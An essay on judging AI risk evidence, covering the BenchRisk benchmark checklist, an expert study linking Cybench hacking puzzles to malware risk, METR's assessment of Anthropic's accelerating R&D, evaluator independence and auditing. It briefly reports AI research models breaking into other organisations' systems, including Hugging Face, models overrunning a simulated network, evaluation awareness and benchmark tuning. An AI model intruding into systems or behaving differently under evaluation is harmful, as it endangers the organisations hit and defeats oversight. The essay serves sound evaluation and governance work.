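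Experts assign each fault a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. The risk is severity times likelihood. A mitigation lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the drop in risk. For example, one fault, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune a model to it. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts such runs, which lowers the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense with no such restriction, earns no points for this fault.

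McGregor and colleagues add up the points under five headings and convert them to a scale from 0 to 100. Correctness concerns bias in the results, and consistency concerns random variation. Comprehensiveness is whether the questions cover what the benchmark claims to cover, intelligibility is whether users will understand the results, and longevity is whether the scores will stay meaningful.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
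|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 |

Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less for longevity. Most came from academics, who publish their questions so that other researchers can repeat the test, but this also lets developers train models on the questions. Important parts of AILuminate and of the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, are secret. Sixteen of the benchmarks had no safeguard against another common fault, which was choosing a task too broad for any set of questions to reasonably cover.

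BenchRisk itself does only moderately well on the checklist. Five of its authors separately scored BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their kappa was 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the published scores, a second reviewer checked the first reviewer's work, which should have removed some errors.

AILuminate's top score should also be treated with some caution. The benchmark shares an author with BenchRisk, and many of the faults and fixes on the list came from the AILuminate designers' work on their own problems. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they examined first. However, the earlier version of AILuminate scored only 41, even though it was the first they examined and also shares an author with BenchRisk.

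A more serious weakness is that nobody has shown that people make better decisions when they use a high-scoring benchmark. McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly AI models caught up with humans on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, as its longevity score would suggest, but they say seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions from. They also found no significant relationship between their scores and those of BetterBench, another system for judging benchmark quality. They think the two systems measure different things, which is plausible, but the result doesn't independently support either system.

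The plan is for benchmark designers to score their own work in future, and BenchRisk's maintainers will not ask for evidence. Designers know things about their benchmarks that outsiders cannot see, but if companies begin to choose benchmarks by their BenchRisk scores, designers will also have a reason to score generously. German banks knew their borrowers better than the regulator did, and they reported lower risks where those estimates determined how much capital they had to hold.

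The list of 57 faults is probably more useful than the total scores. GPQA's mean of 43 combines a good score for correctness with a near-zero score for longevity, so a GPQA result might have been sound when the test was new but be nearly useless now. An assessor would learn more by asking which faults could change the decision they have to make.

### From a score to a probability

Even a faultless benchmark does not measure how much harm a model could do. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that harm by asking experts. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

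In the scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into the systems of a large American company and installs malware to steal data or extort money. Earlier forecasters had put the group's chance of creating the malware without AI at 25%. The researchers showed the experts five puzzles in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none of the harder ones.

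Nine of the twenty invited experts took part in a two-hour online workshop, in two groups. For each puzzle, they had 15 minutes to read a description, make an estimate, discuss it and revise it. Two experts left halfway through the workshop, and the researchers later excluded another two who had misunderstood the question, so the last three rows of the table use estimates from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B.

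| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI could solve | Final estimates, Group A | Final estimates, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Members of Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy. Real malware has to handle many connected problems at once, and few criminals know how to use an AI model well. METR's critics make much the same point about its tasks.

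The average for the hardest puzzle is 58%, a figure nobody on the panel believed. It is 12 points below the lowest estimate in Group A and 20 points above both estimates in Group B. The average also depends on who happened to stay to the end. With two people from Group A and three from Group B, it would have been about 51%.

The five estimates were not independent either, so the panel is closer to two opinions than to five. One member of Group B first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle and changed this to 30% after the discussion. The two who stayed gave the same final answer to each of the last three questions.

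Murray and colleagues call the work a pilot and acknowledge most of its problems. Some experts felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles kept getting harder. The experts had little time, and they were unsure how strong the company's defences were or whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some puzzles may have taken people a long time because they were tedious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped write the puzzle descriptions, although one of Cybench's creators reviewed them. One of the study's authors also sat on the panel.

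The results also became outdated quickly. The leading models of late 2024 could reliably solve most puzzles that took people up to about half an hour, and the study estimated the criminals' chance of success with such help at 30% to 35%. The models that took over AISI's hardest simulated network in 2026 are almost certainly beyond the top of this scale, so the mapping gives only the disputed last row for them.

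The disagreement is still useful because it is specific enough to test. Researchers could give people with the skills of an ordinary criminal group a strong AI model and ask them to get harmless test malware past a simulated company's defences. Group A's estimate of about 70% implies 17 or 18 successes in 25 independent attempts, and Group B's 38% implies 9 or 10. If the researchers sided with Group A whenever there were at least 14 successes, they would pick the wrong group only about one time in 20. The simulated defences might be unrealistic, but such a trial would address the question much more directly than another set of puzzles. Murray and colleagues also recommend such trials.

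### From a probability to expected harm

Malware is only one of six parts in the full scenario. An analyst who wants the expected harm per year has to multiply them all:

expected harm = groups × attempts per group × P(entry) × P(malware) × P(reaching the goal) × damage per attack

Each probability assumes that the previous steps succeeded. In an invented example, 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, the steps have probabilities of 20%, 25% and 40%, and each successful attack causes $5 million in damage. That gives 10 successful attacks and $50 million in expected harm a year. If AI raises the chance of creating malware from 25% to 38%, the expected harm rises to $76 million. At 70%, it is $140 million.

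This calculation assumes that AI changes nothing else, which is unlikely. A model that helps with malware may also write better phishing emails and attract more criminals. Doubling three of the six parts multiplies the harm by eight, so a study of only one part can badly understate the total effect.

The errors in the six estimates also multiply. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power √6). The $50 million could then easily be $9 million or $270 million. If the same experts supply all six estimates and share a mistaken view of AI, the errors will not cancel, and in the worst case the product is wrong by a factor of 64.

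### The dispute over false precision

A critic can fairly say that such a calculation only makes guesses look scientific, as S&P's CDO software did. A reader who sees "58%" will not picture five people in an online meeting whose estimates differed by almost a factor of two. On this view, an honest assessor would say that nobody knows.

But a developer still has to decide whether to release its model, and the decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose extra safeguards would cost $20 million and would prevent an accident costing $2 billion. A company that skips them to save money is acting as if the chance of the accident were below 1%. If the company states this figure, other people can ask where it came from, whereas calling the risk "very low" gives them nothing definite to dispute. The word "unlikely" caused the same problem in Anthropic's survey.

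Numbers also let people find out who judges well. People could check Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon, and the much higher guess that replaced it, because both were numbers. Under SR 11-7, banks whose models relied on expert judgment were likewise expected to test that judgment against outcomes, and they could report a range instead of a single figure to avoid "spurious precision".

The case for stating probabilities is strong when events will soon test them, but much weaker for a catastrophe that may never happen, because an estimate of 1% is hardly easier to check than "very low". A number can still show where people disagree. Without numbers, the two groups in the Cybench study might both have called the help from AI "significant" and thought they agreed.

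Much of the false precision comes from averaging, which assessors can avoid. Murray and colleagues printed every expert's estimates, with many of their reasons, in an appendix. A decision-maker who reads "38% or about 70%, depending on how much the puzzles resemble real attacks" knows how uncertain the experts are and what research would help most. A regulator who put the average into a formula would lose that information and give companies a reason to look for more optimistic experts.

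## Studying the institutions behind the numbers

JPMorgan kept using models that its own validation group had rejected, a problem that better mathematics would not have fixed. Proponents of institutional analysis conclude that assessors must examine who produces a risk estimate, under what pressure, and who can act on it. Institutional analysis is the study of the incentives, roles, habits and powers of the organisations that produce and use these estimates.

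How much a test result should change an assessor's estimate depends on who reports it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A neutral evaluator would report "not crossed" for 90% of models below the threshold and 20% of models above it, so that report lowers the assessor's estimate to 18%. A company that would have to pay for extra safeguards might report "not crossed" for 98% of models below the threshold and 60% of models above it, so the same report from the company lowers the estimate only to 38%. But if the company reports that its model has crossed the threshold, the estimate rises to 95%, compared with 89% if the neutral evaluator reports it.

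These percentages are invented, but for German banks researchers could measure the bias by comparing different banks' estimates for the same firm.

### Five questions for an assessor

| Question | Where to look | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | Dated test plans and pass marks | Someone changed the pass mark after seeing the results |
| Who pays whom? | Contracts, shareholdings, free computing, job offers | The tester would lose money or access by reporting bad news |
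| How long did the testers have? | Dates of access and limits on use | The test needs more time than they got |
| Who can stop a release? | Laws, contracts, and past uses of the power | Only the people who want the release |
| What happened to past warnings? | Lists of findings, with dates of any fixes | Old findings remain open |

The answers can't prove a number right or wrong. OFHEO earned nothing from a low estimate of risk, yet its stress test failed badly. The answers mainly help an assessor decide which numbers to check first and whether they are likely to be too high or too low.

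### Days instead of weeks

Some outside testers told Axios in July that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

Evaluators who are short of time can rule out only higher success rates. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a success. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network typically took 15 hours each. At that length, an evaluator who can do ten runs at once needs almost 19 days. In five days, the same evaluator could finish 80 runs, and if all of them failed, the success rate could still be nearly 4%.

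*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) is no more specific, describing risk assessment as the work of companies' internal teams, with outside assessment "where appropriate". Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's inner workings, to guard against evaluation awareness.

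Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, says the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, adds that a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal tests, as happened at Hugging Face. An assessor should therefore also ask who can stop a training run or an evaluation, since blocking the release may come too late.

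### What companies do with warnings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. The reports dated from March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under companies' own frameworks.

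The researchers counted 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study counts a response only if the company published it and linked it to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so 86% is probably too high an estimate of the share of warnings they ignored. But even if they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, 43% of the significant findings would have had no response.

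Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, transport and finance. A modest version would require a company to respond publicly to each significant finding by a deadline, even if only to disagree. Evaluators would then at least know which problems to test for again.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. METR was already at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

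METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 140 person-days, compared with 18 for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

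METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

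METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in a capability threshold. As Cotra describes the policy in force since July, a model reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic's progress is that fast.

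In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

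Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

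The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, and nothing shows that Anthropic chose the words to avoid its threshold. But readers could easily have imagined a much lower figure. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Further progress since August could explain the change, or the different audience could, because investors can sue a company that plays down a known risk. Comparing what the company told different audiences revealed a problem that a more precise capability index would not have shown.

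### METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it.

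METR takes no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from it for the assessment. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer, and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

These are real conflicts, but METR's conclusions count against the idea that Anthropic controlled it. METR publicly contradicted the company's risk report while Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market debut ever.

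Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. A bank, by contrast, can't cancel part of its supervisor's examination. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

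Anthropic has since made the arrangement more regular. Under the principles in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

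### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, so it could redact most of METR's most informative evidence on the acceleration. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

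An October review had weaker formal terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be too sensitive to publish.

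Six weeks before METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgment. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk. Cotra therefore thinks outside evaluators should spend less effort certifying companies' claims and more effort producing new evidence, which they should publish as fully as possible.

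Publication would let rival companies copy safety methods that work, which are hard for competitors to share privately. It would also let outside scientists take part, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster development. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had been careful or lenient, which they can't do when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

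Secrecy also has some justification, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress would do harm if it helped rivals go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. Mowshowitz also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Cotra is right that the people bound by a standard need to be able to examine the evidence for it. A confidential finding can still justify a temporary precaution, such as delaying a release while a government body reads the full version. A second evaluator could also study the same confidential files and record its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates differed widely, the public would learn how much the conclusion depended on judgment, without learning any of Anthropic's methods.

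The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) aptly describes METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR had what it called unprecedented access, but readers can examine mostly one benchmark index, on which Anthropic's scores are approaching the ceiling. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

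In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but objects that outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face had itself found the intrusion, though it had not found out whose models were behind it.

### Choosing and paying auditors

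Several American proposals would make outside audits routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports the idea, noting that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private firms that a government would license to audit AI developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five of these firms, whose certification would help a developer in court. A failed California bill would have gone further by protecting certified developers from some lawsuits.

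Supporters argue that private auditors understand the technology better than a government agency would, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. However, developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, much as issuers paid the credit rating agencies, so competition could reward the auditors with the least demanding standards.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay claims even if it underestimated the risk, so it has a reason to estimate it accurately and to charge careless developers more.

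Insurance premiums should reflect risk reasonably well for harms that are fairly common and not too large, because claims soon show which insurers judged well. They work much less well for catastrophes. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, but the insurance pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million a year and everyone else's is $495 million, so the premium would reflect only 1% of the expected harm.

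Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgment. AIG put its own capital behind mortgage CDOs and still misjudged them badly. For the largest risks, a regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work. The auditor would then have less reason to please the developer, though the regulator would still have to check that the auditor was competent.

### Silicon Valley Bank

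Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is discouraging in light of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had already identified many of its problems and had legal powers that METR lacks.

The bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

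One of the bank's risk measures estimated how much its economic value would fall if interest rates rose. The result depends heavily on how long the bank expects depositors to leave their money at low rates. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of capital. The bonds lose about 5% of their value for each percentage-point rise in rates, so a two-point rise costs $10 billion. Cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, which offsets part of the loss. If the deposits behave like one-year debt, the offset is about $1.8 billion and the net loss of $8.2 billion exceeds the bank's capital. If they behave like three-year debt, the offset is $5.5 billion and the net loss is $4.5 billion.

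Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it began assuming that its deposits would stay longer, which lowered its measured risk without removing any risk from its balance sheet. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which Barr led and published in April 2023, found the new assumption poorly supported. The bank also adopted less conservative assumptions for its liquidity stress tests after poor results. Ten years before the deposit change, a new VaR model had similarly lowered the measured risk of JPMorgan's trades.

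The five questions would have raised serious concerns well before March 2023. The bank chose its own assumptions and changed them when the results were inconvenient. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

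Supervisors knew most of this, but they acted slowly. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, yet they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for that risk when the bank collapsed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

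The case also supports people who would rather improve the numbers. The bank's annual report for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, compared with about $16 billion of total equity. Subtracting one from the other showed how little equity would be left if the bank had to sell the bonds. That calculation was a more specific warning than the count of open findings, since similar banks had about ten each and most of those banks survived.

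The same questions apply to the review. The Federal Reserve was judging its own work, and Barr, who favoured stricter rules, blamed the failure partly on the looser rules and lighter supervision of earlier years. Bowman later called for an independent investigation. But the Fed published many of its confidential supervisory records on the bank, so outsiders could check much of the account.

Barr proposed that banks with poor risk management should face extra capital or liquidity requirements, or limits on payments to shareholders, until they fixed the problems. An AI regulator could similarly attach a deadline to each serious finding. A developer that missed the deadline would have to stop the activity in question, such as running large groups of agents without monitoring, until an outside evaluator confirmed the fix.
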